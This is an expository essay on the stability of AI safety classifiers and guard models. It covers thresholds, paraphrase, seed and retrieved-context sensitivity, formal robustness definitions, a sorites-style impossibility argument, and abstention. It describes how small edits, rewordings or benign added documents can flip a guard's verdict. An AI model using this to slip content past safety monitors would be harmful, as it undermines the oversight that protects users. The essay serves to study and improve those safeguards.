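# Whether safety classifications of model behaviour are stable under small perturbations

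## What a safety verdict is and what counts as a small change

A safety classifier is a rule that sorts what an AI system reads, writes or computes into two classes, safe and unsafe. Companies that run chatbots use one classifier to screen the user's prompts and often another to screen the main model's replies. Many of these classifiers are language models trained or prompted for the job, usually called guard models. The verdict usually determines whether a prompt or reply is blocked, so it matters whether the verdict would change if the user made a typo or the operator compressed the guard model to save memory. Most of the vocabulary for discussing this comes from image recognition, where researchers showed around 2013 that changes too faint to see can alter how a neural network classifies a picture. A smaller part comes from philosophers' work on vague words such as "heap" and "bald".

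### Scores and thresholds

Nearly every safety classifier computes a score and compares it with a threshold. Suppose a guard model gives a chatbot's reply an unsafe score of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the operator has set the threshold at 0.5. The verdict is unsafe, and the margin, which is the distance between the score and the threshold, is 0.12. Replies with scores of 0.51 and 0.99 would get the same verdict.

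When the guard is a language model, the score often comes from the probabilities of two answer words. Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, instructed models that take both images and text to answer Yes if an image and a question were safe together and No if they were not. They then took the raw outputs for the two words, z_Yes and z_No, and computed

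P(safe) = exp(z_Yes) / (exp(z_Yes) + exp(z_No)).

An unsafe score of 0.62 is a P(safe) of 0.38, which means that z_No exceeds z_Yes by about 0.49. Any change that closes this gap flips the verdict. (Some authors let a high score mean unsafe and others let it mean safe. Nothing depends on the choice, but it is easy to misread a table over it.)

Whoever runs the system chooses the threshold. The guard in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), built for prompts in Bangla, refuses a prompt whose unsafe score reaches 0.43, or 0.35 in deployments that need to catch more. The same model therefore refuses the same prompt, with a score of 0.40, under the second setting but not the first. A threshold can also work poorly on requests other than those used to choose it. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports that a threshold chosen on one collection of requests to a Llama model blocked 69 of 70 harmless requests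 in another collection, where harmful and legitimate requests concerned the same material.

### Text, internal states and whole models

A safety classifier can judge a model's activations instead of its text. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a language model computes at every token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes a prompt. A probe is a small function, often just a weighted sum, that turns those numbers into a score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts that probes began as a way to find out what information a network's internal states carry. Engineers have since made them into monitors, partly because a probe reuses numbers that the main model has already computed and so needs much less computation than a second language model. The linear probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) score each token of a reply as it appears. A single token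 with an unusual activation could cause a harmless reply to be flagged, so the scores are averaged over neighbouring tokens and only a consistent run of high scores counts.

A verdict can also cover an entire model. MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades chat systems in its AILuminate benchmark by how often their replies violate a safety standard. A system is graded Excellent if fewer than 0.1% of its replies are violations. The other grades depend on a comparison with a reference system, and a system with more than three times the reference's violations is graded Poor. This is again a score with cut-offs, but the score is a rate over many replies. In a test with 10,000 replies, a system would lose the top grade if its violations rose from nine to ten.

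### Kinds of small change

To test whether a verdict survives small changes, we have to define which changes count as small. This set of changes is called the perturbation budget, and researchers have used several that have little in common.

The oldest definition of a small change comes from images. A picture is a list of pixel values, so it can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. The budget of allowed changes is every point within some distance ε of it, called the "ε-ball". The same definition works for activations and for embeddings, which are the vectors language models use to represent words and sentences. For raw text, the natural counterpart limits the number of edits, for example by allowing all strings that differ from the original in at most k characters or tokens.

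A paraphrase is a small change in a different sense, because it can replace almost every word and still keep the meaning. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) give the example of a guard model that labels a reply safe if it scores above 0.5. The reply "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." scored 0.98, but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." scored 0.41, so the guard labelled a refusal unsafe.

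Added context is harmless text placed beside the item being classified, without changing the item. Many chatbots retrieve documents to help answer a question, and *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports that adding benign Wikipedia documents shifts guard verdicts towards safe. As a result, guards wrongly flag fewer innocent questions but miss more harmful ones.

A new sampling seed is an even smaller change from the user's side. Language models normally pick each next token partly at random, and the seed fixes the random draws. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four mid-sized models under 20 combinations of seed and temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Another language model labelled each reply a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. The label changed at least once for 18 to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. At temperature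 zero, where a model always takes its most probable token, 5 to 12% still changed from seed to seed, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences in the hardware and noise in the labelling model. The verdict may therefore change because the reply does, even if the classifier applies the same rule.

The last kind of change alters the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and leaves the input unchanged. A common example is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Further training also changes the weights. The definitions below apply to these changes too, except that the point that moves is in the space of weights.

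### Why distance is a poor stand-in for meaning

Budgets that count edits or measure distance are convenient because a computer can check them. But the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how far the meaning has moved, and small edits often change whether a text is safe while large ones leave it unchanged. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues pair the question "Can I stand behind the railing?" with "Can I stand beyond the railing?", shown with a picture of a railing at the edge of a drop. These questions should get different verdicts, even though they share five of their seven distinct words, an overlap of 0.71. The two refusals above should get the same verdict, although they share only two words out of ten, an overlap of 0.2.

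*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) reports this pattern in purpose-written test sentences. The average overlap with the original instruction was about 0.72 for reversals and about 0.06 for faithful restatements. This is because a writer can negate a sentence by inserting or swapping one word, but has to replace nearly all the words to restate it in new ones.

Embeddings capture meaning only partly, though that is their purpose. Frias audited a deployed check that compares the embeddings of an instruction and its rewrite and flags the rewrite when their cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way) drops below 0.60. Changing "Withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96, and the check caught none of 56 such reversals. The corpora are small, and Frias also found that when the amount of shared wording was held equal, the best two of nine embedding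 set-ups distinguished reversals from paraphrases fairly well. The vectors therefore contain some information about meaning, but in ordinary use shared wording affects the similarity score much more.

Proofs about an ε-ball around a sentence have a further problem, which *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) calls the embedding gap. Every point near an image is another image, but hardly any points near a sentence's embedding correspond to a sentence, so a proof about the whole ball may cover almost nothing a person could type. The few sentences that do fall inside may not belong there. In the paper's example, a region built around questions of the form "are you human?" could also include "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question. For guard models, *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) regards a tractable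 and meaningful neighbourhood in token space as an open problem and works in the classifier's activation space instead.

### Four definitions

Here s(x) is the score of an input x, f(x) is the verdict, and d(x, x′) is the distance between two inputs under the budget in use. People use "stable" for at least four properties, which differ in whether they hold the score or the verdict fixed and in the order of "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃).

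Tolerance is the strongest demand:

∃δ > 0 ∀x ∀x′: d(x, x′) ≤ δ ⇒ f(x) = f(x′).

A classifier is tolerant if there is a single distance δ, the same across the whole input space, such that no two inputs within δ of each other receive different verdicts. The word comes from the philosopher Crispin Wright. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) calls a vague term tolerant if, whenever it applies to one of two barely different cases, it also applies to the other. For example, one grain of wheat never seems to make the difference between a heap and no heap.

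Continuity concerns the score and leaves the verdict out of it:

∀x ∀η > 0 ∃δ > 0 ∀x′: d(x, x′) ≤ δ ⇒ |s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ η.

For any allowed change in the score, however small, some limit on the change to the input will keep the score within that range. That limit may vary between inputs and may be extremely small, so engineers tend to want a stronger guarantee. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) sets out two. One fixes in advance the allowed changes to both the input and the output. The other, Lipschitz robustness, caps the ratio of the output change to the input change.

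Local robustness is about the verdict at one given input x, with a stated budget ε:

∀x′: d(x, x′) ≤ ε ⇒ f(x′) = f(x).

This is the definition that Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, use, and it is what most papers on adversarial robustness measure. Global robustness asks for the same thing between all pairs of inputs, but lets the classifier abstain, which means giving no verdict, written ⊥:

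∀x₁ ∀x₂: d(x₁, x₂) ≤ ε ⇒ f(x₁) = f(x₂), or f(x₁) = ⊥, or f(x₂) = ⊥.

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) introduced this version because local robustness cannot hold at every point of a continuous space unless the classifier is degenerate. Any other classifier has inputs arbitrarily close to the boundary between its classes. Without the ⊥, global robustness becomes tolerance with δ set to ε, which no non-trivial classifier has, according to *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023).

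A toy classifier can have some of these properties without the others. Its input is a single number between 0 and 1, its score equals the input, and its verdict is unsafe from 0.5 upwards and safe below. The score is continuous, because keeping the input within η keeps the score within η. The verdict at 0.62 is locally robust for any budget up to 0.12, and the verdict at 0.501 for any budget up to 0.001. Yet the classifier is not tolerant, because however small δ > 0 is, 0.5 is unsafe while 0.5 − δ/2 is safe. With a budget of 0.001, local robustness holds at 99.8% of all inputs, so a random sample of test points could easily contain no failures. If the classifier instead abstains from 0.45 up to 0.55, every safe input is more than 0.1 away from every unsafe one, and the classifier is globally robust for a budget of 0.1.

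Two different strings are always at least one edit apart, so when δ is below 1, every classifier trivially satisfies the formulas for tolerance and continuity. The smallest useful δ for text edits is therefore 1, and tolerance then means that no single edit to any string changes its verdict. Continuity is a meaningful requirement only where different points can be arbitrarily close, as with embeddings, activations and weights.

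### Stable, correct and provable

None of the four definitions requires a verdict to be correct. A guard that labels everything safe satisfies all of them for every budget, but it is useless. Certificates, which are proofs that a verdict cannot change within a stated budget, don't require correctness either. Brau and colleagues note that if a model is confidently wrong about an input, a certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that researchers often describe a certificate as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, when it bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different verdict. An input that an attacker has already manipulated can therefore carry a valid certificate. For this reason, the usual measure, robust accuracy, counts an input only if the verdict on it is both correct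 and locally robust.

Being robust and being provably robust are also logically independent, according to Brau and colleagues, who give an example in each direction. Heavy training on distorted inputs may make a model hard to fool while leaving no practical way to prove it. Conversely, a simple formula gives the exact distance from any input to a linear classifier's boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

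A robustness claim also depends on who makes the changes. "No change within the budget flips the verdict" is a worst-case statement, "a random change rarely flips it" is an average-case one, and the gap between them can be very large. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues drew random points from the balls around small test images and found their robustness conditions satisfied in more than 98% of draws. But a verifier, a program that reasons about the whole ball at once, could establish robustness for at most 1.5% of the images on an ordinarily trained network. Damaging changes are rare in a high-dimensional ball, so random sampling seldom finds them, but a directed search can find them with little computation. Average-case figures therefore suit a guard whose users merely phrase things differently, but they are a poor guide to what happens when a user is trying to flip the verdict. Testing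 by hired attackers falls in between because, as Kezins and colleagues put it, it shows only the absence of the attacks tried. Probabilistic robustness is a formal middle position, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defines as robustness to most perturbations in the budget rather than all of them.

### Changes that ought to alter the verdict

A guard can be too stable. It should give different answers for "behind the railing" and "beyond the railing". Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues collected 57 such pairs of questions, each differing in one word or number, including "Can I plug my computer in here?" and "Can I plug my finger in here?". The image captions in *MiSCHiEF* (2026) are paired in the same way, with a man drinking soda from his bottle in one caption and gasoline in the other. A guard that is locally robust with a budget of one word gives both members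 of such a pair the same verdict, so it must get at least one wrong.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested a model that classifies handwritten digits. Its verdicts were certified correct on 87% of test images for any change of up to 0.4 in each pixel. They altered images within that limit until people read a different digit. The model agreed with human readers on 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand. The certificates were sound, but the limit was too wide because it allowed changes that altered the right answer.

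What one wants, then, is stability only where the true label t stays the same:

∀x′: d(x, x′) ≤ ε and t(x′) = t(x) ⇒ f(x′) = f(x).

Small changes include more than paraphrases. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) gives the example of changing "Describe the hunting behavior of domestic cats" to "Describe the sleeping behavior of domestic cats". The meaning changes, but both requests are harmless, so the verdict should stay the same.

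The formula's weakness is that nobody has t, and anyone who did would not need a classifier. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always puts inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a distance, one could label any new input by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. Pinneri and Louizos take a more practical approach that doesn't use distance. They generate paraphrases of a reply and require the same verdict on all of them. This still requires a way to decide which rewordings are paraphrases, and in their experiments they mostly used another language model to judge whether each candidate kept the meaning.

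## Tolerance, or whether a verdict can survive every small change

A safety classifier cannot be tolerant if a series of small changes leads from an input it labels safe to one it labels unsafe, because at least one of those changes must alter the verdict. This argument is the sorites paradox (from *soros*, Greek for heap), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. It has few premises, and people have challenged each of them.

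### A chain of prompts

Consider the prompt "Write a poster telling drivers to pass the school at 20 km/h." A guard model should label it safe. Now raise the speed by 1 km/h at a time until the poster tells drivers to pass the school at 200 km/h, which is dangerous advice. The chain has 181 prompts and 180 steps. If the guard tolerates a change of 1 km/h, the argument runs as follows:

1. The guard labels the 20 km/h prompt safe.
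2. For every speed n from 20 to 199, the guard gives the prompts for n and n + 1 the same verdict.
3. Therefore the guard labels the 200 km/h prompt safe.

The same steps in reverse, starting from the 200 km/h prompt labelled unsafe, prove that the guard blocks the 20 km/h poster. A tolerant guard therefore allows both posters or blocks both. A guard that gets both right must change its verdict between two speeds 1 km/h apart, say 59 and 60. Using steps of 0.1 km/h doesn't help, because it only makes the chain 1,800 steps long.

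Crispin Wright's work on tolerance in the 1970s was about vague words. For these words, the second premise is hard to give up because ordinary speakers seem to follow it. Graff (1997), in *The Phenomena of Vagueness*, gives the example of a thin man who weighs 100 pounds. If a thin man always stays thin when he gains an ounce, this man will still be thin after gaining 400 pounds. Most philosophers agree that the premise about the ounce must be rejected, but Graff points out that a solution to the paradox should also explain why the premise seemed true. Engineers have less to explain, because a guard is a program with a cut-off and nobody has to believe that it treats 59 and 60 alike.

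### The argument without steps

Embeddings, activations and weights vary continuously, so no point has a next point, and there is no obvious chain to follow. In "A Topological Sorites" (2010), Zach Weber and Mark Colyvan adapted the argument to such spaces. They replaced "neighbours share a verdict" with local constancy, which means that every point has some region around it, however small, where the verdict doesn't change. They replaced the chain with a connected space, which is one that can't be divided into two non-empty parts so that every point has some region around it lying entirely in its own part.

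A locally constant verdict on a connected space is the same everywhere. Local constancy means that every safe point has a neighbourhood containing only safe points, and every unsafe point has a neighbourhood containing only unsafe points. The set of safe points and the set of unsafe points are therefore both open. A connected space cannot be split into two non-empty, disjoint open sets, so one of these sets must be empty.

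We can also say where local constancy fails. On a straight line from a safe embedding a to an unsafe embedding b, it fails at the point p where the initial stretch of safe points ends. If p were safe, local constancy would make the points just after it safe too, so the stretch would not end there. If p were unsafe, the points just before it would be unsafe too, so the stretch would have ended earlier.

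### The Dzhafarov theorem

The most general version of the argument needs neither distances nor vague words. *Sorites without vagueness I* (2010) applies it to any system that responds to stimuli, whether an organism, a gadget or a set of rules. The exact statement, as Dzhafarov (2016), in *A note on the reverse mathematics of the sorites*, gives it, uses three definitions:

- A *V-space* is a set X together with, for each x in X, a non-empty collection of subsets of X that contain x. These subsets are the vicinities of x, and each represents one sense in which other points are close to x.
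- A *cover* is a choice of one vicinity Vₓ for every x in X.
- Two points a and b are *connected* if for every cover there is a finite sequence x₀, …, x_k that starts at a and ends at b, such that the chosen vicinities of x_j and x_{j+1} overlap for every j < k.

**Theorem.** Let π be a function from X to any set Y. If a and b are connected and π(a) ≠ π(b), then there is an x in X such that π is not constant on any vicinity of x.

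Suppose, for contradiction, that every x has a vicinity on which π is constant, and choose one such vicinity for each x. These vicinities form a cover, so there is a finite sequence of points from a to b in which consecutive points have overlapping vicinities. Take any point y in the overlap between the vicinities of x_j and x_{j+1}. Since π is constant on both vicinities, π(x_j) = π(y) = π(x_{j+1}). Repeating this along the sequence gives π(a) = π(b), which contradicts the assumption that π(a) ≠ π(b).

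For a guard model, X is the set of possible prompts, Y is the set of verdicts and π is the guard. The theorem places no condition on how π works, so better training or a larger model cannot avoid it. It also rules out a weaker form of tolerance, in which each point has its own vicinity, as small as the space allows, instead of one distance δ for the entire space.

Rizza (2013), in *Deconstructing a topological sorites*, objects that Weber and Colyvan's argument may support the opposite lesson, that sorites-type paradoxes cannot arise in a cohesive environment. A paradox needs premises that all look true, but once someone knows that a space is connected and that the verdict differs between two of its points, the proof gives them a reason to reject local constancy. This objection matters for the theory of vagueness, where the dispute is over whether ordinary words are incoherent, but it does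 not affect the mathematics. For classifiers, it is natural to follow Rizza and read the result as an impossibility theorem.

Some philosophers would rather keep every premise and accept that the truth about borderline cases is inconsistent. Beall (2011), in *Finding tolerance without gluts*, attributes this view to Weber, Colyvan and Graham Priest, but thinks one can have its benefits without the inconsistency. Accepting the inconsistency does not help a classifier. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov (2015), in *Classificatory Sorites, Probabilistic Supervenience, and Rule-Making*, imagine a person who may answer "heap", "not a heap", "both" or "neither". The answer "both" describes a contradiction, but it is still one definite answer, distinct from the other three. Adding "both" to a guard's outputs only makes the set Y larger, and the theorem holds for every Y.

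The theorem shows that a jump exists but gives no reason to put it in one place rather than another. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov suspect that this makes the paradox so persuasive, because people notice that they cannot justify a particular boundary and conclude that there cannot be one. Some philosophers, known as epistemicists, hold that words like "heap" have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover. By contrast, if a consistent classifier has one cut-off on a scale from 0 to 1, n questions are enough to locate it to within 2⁻ⁿ. Operators also have some grounds for choosing a cut-off, such as how much a missed harmful prompt would matter. These grounds don't favour 0.43 over 0.4301, but an operator who needs a cut-off still has to pick one.

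### Whether small steps connect safe inputs to unsafe ones

Connectedness depends more on the kind of input than the other premises do. It always holds for text under single-character edits, because you can turn one prompt into another by deleting the original a character at a time and then typing the new one. Two prompts of m and n characters are therefore at most m + n edits apart.

Shorter chains are usually possible. Two paired questions from Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues, "Can I plug my computer in here?" and "Can I plug my finger in here?", are six edits apart: computer, fomputer, fimputer, finputer, finguter, fingter, finger. A guard that classifies both questions correctly changes its verdict at one or more of these edits. A classifier that accepts any string also gives a verdict on the fimputer question, though nobody is likely to ask it and one could reasonably not care about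 the result. Excluding nonsensical prompts would not make tolerance hold in general, because every prompt in the poster chain is sensible.

Embeddings and activations are vectors, and a straight line joins any two vectors. The theorem therefore applies to any probe that assigns every vector one of the two verdicts and uses both. But the activations that real prompts produce may lie in separate clusters, with the boundary in the empty space between them. The probe could then be stable on every input it receives in practice.

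The distance between the safe and unsafe clusters limits how much tolerance a correct classifier can have. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* contains a lemma that if a classifier is locally robust with budget ε at two points and gives them different verdicts, the points are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise the point halfway between them would be within ε of both and would need both verdicts. So if a safe input and an unsafe one are 2ε apart or closer, no classifier can be both correct and robust at budget ε on the pair. Collecting more data can reduce the smallest distance between a known safe input and a known unsafe one, but cannot increase it.

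Paraphrase is different if each rewording in a chain means exactly the same as the one before. The last rewording then means the same as the first, so no such chain leads from a harmless request to a harmful one. A guard could therefore give the same verdict to all exact paraphrases without becoming trivial. But if a language model approves each rewording because its meaning is close enough to that of the one before, small shifts can add up over many rounds, and the sorites argument applies again.

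Dzhafarov also states the theorem in the other direction. If the only vicinity of x is the set of all points with the same verdict as x, then π is tolerant by construction, and no two points with different verdicts are connected. The theorem therefore does not rule out the weaker demand that verdicts be stable under small changes that preserve the true label. If two inputs count as close only when they share the true label, no chain of close inputs connects a safe input to an unsafe one, and a perfect classifier meets the demand.

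### Whether the verdict depends on the input alone

The theorem assumes that π is a function, so the same input always gets the same verdict, a property Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov call supervenience. Language models often lack it because of random sampling, as Larsen's tests with different seeds showed. Tolerance still fails without supervenience, because if the same prompt sent twice can get different verdicts, the verdict can change even when the prompt does not.

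A random classifier has a probability p(x) of labelling each input x unsafe. This probability is a function of the input, so the theorem applies to it. If p is 0 for one prompt and 1 for another that is connected to it, p cannot be constant around every point in between. But a probability can change gradually. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov give the example of a big rusty balance that is close to tipping. It seems absurd that one extra atom could tip it, but much less absurd that the atom could very slightly raise the chance of tipping.

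Suppose a guard draws its threshold at random between 0.4 and 0.6 for each prompt. A prompt with an unsafe score of 0.45 is judged unsafe 25% of the time, and a prompt with a score of 0.46 is judged unsafe 30% of the time. The probability has no jump, but the user still receives one verdict, and the operator can no longer predict it. If the operator restores predictability by blocking every prompt whose probability of being judged unsafe is at least one half, the jump returns at a score of 0.5. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov cite a theorem that a probability distribution over probabilities is equivalent to a single probability. A guard that also picks at random how to draw its threshold therefore still has one probability, p(x), of judging each prompt x unsafe.

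*Vagueness* (2026) summarises the contextualist view that the conversational context shifts slightly at each step of the sorites, so that the tolerance premise equivocates between contexts. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Diana Raffman's version. A speaker going along a series of colours from blue to green eventually switches to "not blue", and at that moment also becomes disposed to call the previous few colours "not blue", though they had just counted as "blue". The speaker never draws a line between two neighbouring colours while looking at both. In this version, tolerance holds in a weaker form that applies only to neighbours considered together.

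One can build a guard of this kind by having it read two posters at a time and label both unsafe if their average speed is at least 60 km/h, and both safe otherwise. It labels 59 and 60 safe when they are shown together, but 60 and 61 unsafe. It never separates two neighbours within a pair, yet it allows posters for 20 km/h and blocks posters for 200. However, its verdict on the 60 km/h poster depends on which poster is next to it. This is hardly an improvement for an operator, since sensitivity to harmless context is itself a defect in a guard.

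The theorem also applies to verdicts that depend on context if we count the context as part of the input. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov suggest this for responses that depend on earlier stimuli, treating the whole sequence as the new stimulus. In the poster example the input becomes the pair, and the move from (59, 60) to (60, 61) changes each number by 1 and flips the verdict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, critics of contextualism make the related complaint that it explains how a person behaves when led through the series step by step but does not address the series itself, which exists whether or not anyone is led through it. Contextualism may well be right about how people use words, but for a guard it replaces a jump between neighbouring prompts with a jump between neighbouring contexts.

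### Whether "small" must mean the same everywhere

Another way to save tolerance is to let the permitted change shrink near the boundary. On a continuum, this defeats the step-by-step argument. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov present this as a dialogue between Eubulides and a rational person called Alex. They discuss a rule that sorts the numbers from 0 to 1 into "close to 1" and "not close to 1" at some cut-off v. Eubulides wants Alex to agree that a sufficiently small increase never makes a number close to 1. Alex can agree for every number x below v, because he can always choose an increase smaller than v − x. If v is 0.5 and each step covers half the remaining distance, the series runs 0, 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on, and never reaches 0.5.

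This does not refute the theorem, which already allows a different vicinity for each point. Every number except 0.5 has a vicinity where the verdict is constant, and the theorem guarantees only that at least one such exception exists.

Even when every point has a vicinity in which the verdict stays constant, there may be no algorithm that finds one for each point. Dzhafarov constructs a V-space in which every point has such a vicinity, and a computer can calculate both the verdicts and the vicinities. Yet any table listing one constant-verdict vicinity for each point could be used to solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops, and which no algorithm can solve. The space is artificial and does not resemble any real guard.

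The smallest change to a text is one edit, so a useful stability requirement must cover at least single edits. The requirement could exempt strings next to the boundary between verdicts, but if the guard gives those strings ordinary verdicts, its users can't tell which verdicts are fragile. If the guard abstains on those strings instead, users can see which ones are exempt.

### Abstaining near the boundary

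Global robustness permits abstention (⊥) and forbids only opposite verdicts within the budget ε. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* pictures the result as a strip at least ε wide between the classes, in which the classifier always abstains. Any classifier f can be turned into one of this kind by a simple rule:

g(x) = f(x) if f gives the same verdict at every point within ε/2 of x, and g(x) = ⊥ otherwise.

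To prove that g is globally robust with budget ε, suppose that it is not. Then there are two points x₁ and x₂, at most ε apart, with g(x₁) = safe and g(x₂) = unsafe. Let m be the midpoint between them, which is at most ε/2 from each. Since g does not abstain at x₁, f(x) = safe for every x within ε/2 of x₁, so f(m) = safe. By the same reasoning at x₂, f(m) = unsafe. But f(m) has only one value, so no such pair exists.

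The proof uses a midpoint between two inputs, which always exists in vector spaces with the usual distances. For text, it can use an intermediate string instead. If two strings are at most 2k edits apart, the shortest sequence of edits between them includes a string at most k edits from each. A guard that abstains unless its verdict stays the same under every change of up to k edits therefore never gives opposite verdicts to strings within 2k edits of each other.

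Suppose a poster guard switches from safe to unsafe at 60 km/h, and the operator wants no opposite verdicts on speeds within 10 km/h of each other. The guard must then abstain wherever a change of up to 5 km/h would flip the verdict, from 55 to 64 km/h. The highest speed it labels safe is 54 and the lowest it labels unsafe is 65, which are 11 km/h apart. It abstains on 10 of the 181 prompts.

For a real network, nobody can check every point within ε/2 one by one. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* instead uses an upper bound on how fast the network's scores can change, known as a Lipschitz bound, and has the network abstain when the top score's lead is too small to rule out a flip. The network sometimes abstains unnecessarily because the bound can exceed the true rate of change. On a standard set of handwritten digits, with a fairly large perturbation budget, the network was correct and certified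 on 63% of the images and was wrong or abstained on the rest.

### The new boundaries

A classifier that can abstain is still a function from inputs to outputs, with three outputs instead of two, so the Dzhafarov theorem applies to it as well. The poster guard now has two abrupt changes instead of one, one of them between 54, which it labels safe, and 55, on which it abstains.

Philosophers met the same difficulty when they added a third category, "borderline", between "heap" and "not a heap". The Stanford Encyclopedia notes the standard objection that vagueness gives no more reason to believe in two sharp boundaries than in one. Adding another category between "safe" and "borderline" would create more boundaries. No finite number of extra outputs removes the jumps, because the theorem holds for any set of outputs.

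Whether the extra boundaries matter depends on what happens after an abstention. If the operator blocks every prompt on which the guard abstains, users see only two outcomes, allowed and blocked, and the cut-off has moved from 60 to 55. Two prompts 1 km/h apart again get opposite treatment, and the guard's global robustness doesn't help the person who sent the 55 km/h prompt. Allowing all those prompts would move the cut-off to 65 instead. Abstention is more useful if it leads to a different kind of response, such as review by a person or a question to the user about what they want. The final decision must still switch from allowed to blocked at some point, but it is now made after a closer look at the request.

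Abstention is also a drawback when classes genuinely overlap. In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) illustrate this with artificial data in four overlapping classes, where a globally robust network had to abstain on some of the data points themselves. They instead let the network return a small set of labels, provided that small changes to the input do not alter the set. The designer can specify which labels may appear together, such as leopard and jaguar, where confusing the two does little harm. On three image collections with similar or overlapping classes, this lowered the abstention rate and raised certified accuracy.

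A guard that sorts unsafe prompts into types of harm could use the same idea, letting the regions for "threats" and "harassment" touch while keeping a gap between both of them and "safe". But blocking a prompt depends on the gap around "safe", and relaxing that gap would not help, because returning a set that contains both "safe" and "unsafe" amounts to abstaining.

### How much abstention gains

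Allowing a classifier to abstain when it detects a manipulated input can at most double the size of perturbation it can be made to withstand, if one ignores the amount of computation required. Tramèr (2021) proves this in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*.

In this result, a detector is a classifier that may abstain. It is robust on an input x with budget ε if it classifies x itself correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct verdict or abstains. Abstaining on everything does not count, because the detector has to get the unaltered input right. Tramèr turns such a detector into a classifier that never abstains. Given a possibly altered input z, the classifier works as follows:

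1. Run the detector on z. If it gives a verdict, return that verdict.
2. If it abstains, search for any input within ε/2 of z on which it does not abstain, and return the verdict it gives there.
3. If there is no such input, return a verdict at random.

This classifier is correct on every altered version of x within ε/2. Suppose z is such a version. If the detector gives a verdict on z, the verdict is correct, because z is within ε of x. If it abstains, the search must succeed, because x is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. The search may find another input w instead, but w is at most ε/2 from z and z is at most ε/2 from x, so w is at most ε from x and the detector's verdict on w is also correct.

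Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. In the poster example, the procedure recovers exactly the cut-off that abstention had hidden:

| Speed in the prompt | Original guard | Guard that abstains | Verdict after searching within 5 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 54 | safe | safe | safe |
| 55 to 59 | safe | abstains | safe |
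| 60 to 64 | unsafe | abstains | unsafe |
| 65 to 200 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust with budget ε/2 yields a detector robust with budget ε, by the midpoint argument already given. (Tramèr states this for any measure of distance, but the proof needs a midpoint, which some measures do not provide.) The two tasks are therefore equivalent except for the factor of two and the computing time. So if no classifier can reach a given level of robustness with budget ε, no detector can reach it with budget 2ε.

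The main limit of the result is the search in the second step, which for a neural network is an optimisation problem with no known efficient solution. For text, a prompt of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 1.9 trillion variants in which exactly two tokens differ. So the theorem does not provide a usable classifier, and a detector could still be the only practical option. Tramèr replies that, on the evidence, robust classifiers seemed to be held back by a shortage of training data rather than computing time, and the construction needs no more data than the detector did. A claim of a very robust detector therefore deserves as much scepticism as a claim of a classifier robust to half the budget.

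Tramèr applied this test to 14 published image detectors. In 12 cases, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. For example, one detector reportedly reached 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 papers had tested only against fixed attacks not adapted to the detector, and later work broke many of the detectors. Certified results, by contrast, fitted the theorem closely. A certified classifier reached 39% accuracy at one distance, and a certified detector reached 37% at twice that distance.

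The reduction also requires the budget to come from a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, because the proof bounds the distance from x to w by adding the distances from x to z and from z to w. Edit counts obey it, so the result applies to guards that abstain on prompts within a few edits of a different verdict. Budgets such as "any rewording that another model accepts as a paraphrase" need not obey it, because two accepted rewordings in a row can produce a text that the same model would reject as a paraphrase of the original. For such budgets, the theorem does not establish how much a guard gains by abstaining.

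## Continuity of scores and jumps in verdicts

No useful classifier can keep its verdict through every small change to its input, but a weaker requirement is that its score change only slightly when the input does. Neural networks largely meet this requirement on embeddings and activations, because they compute their scores with continuous operations. The verdict still jumps when the score crosses the threshold, as it did in the toy classifier whose score was equal to its input.

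Suppose the score s is continuous on a connected space, with s(a) < τ and s(b) > τ, where τ (tau) is the threshold. Then at least one point scores exactly τ. Otherwise, the points scoring below τ and those scoring above it would split the space into two non-empty open sets, which is impossible in a connected space. Continuity also locates the jumps in the earlier argument about verdicts, since the verdict can jump only where s(x) = τ.

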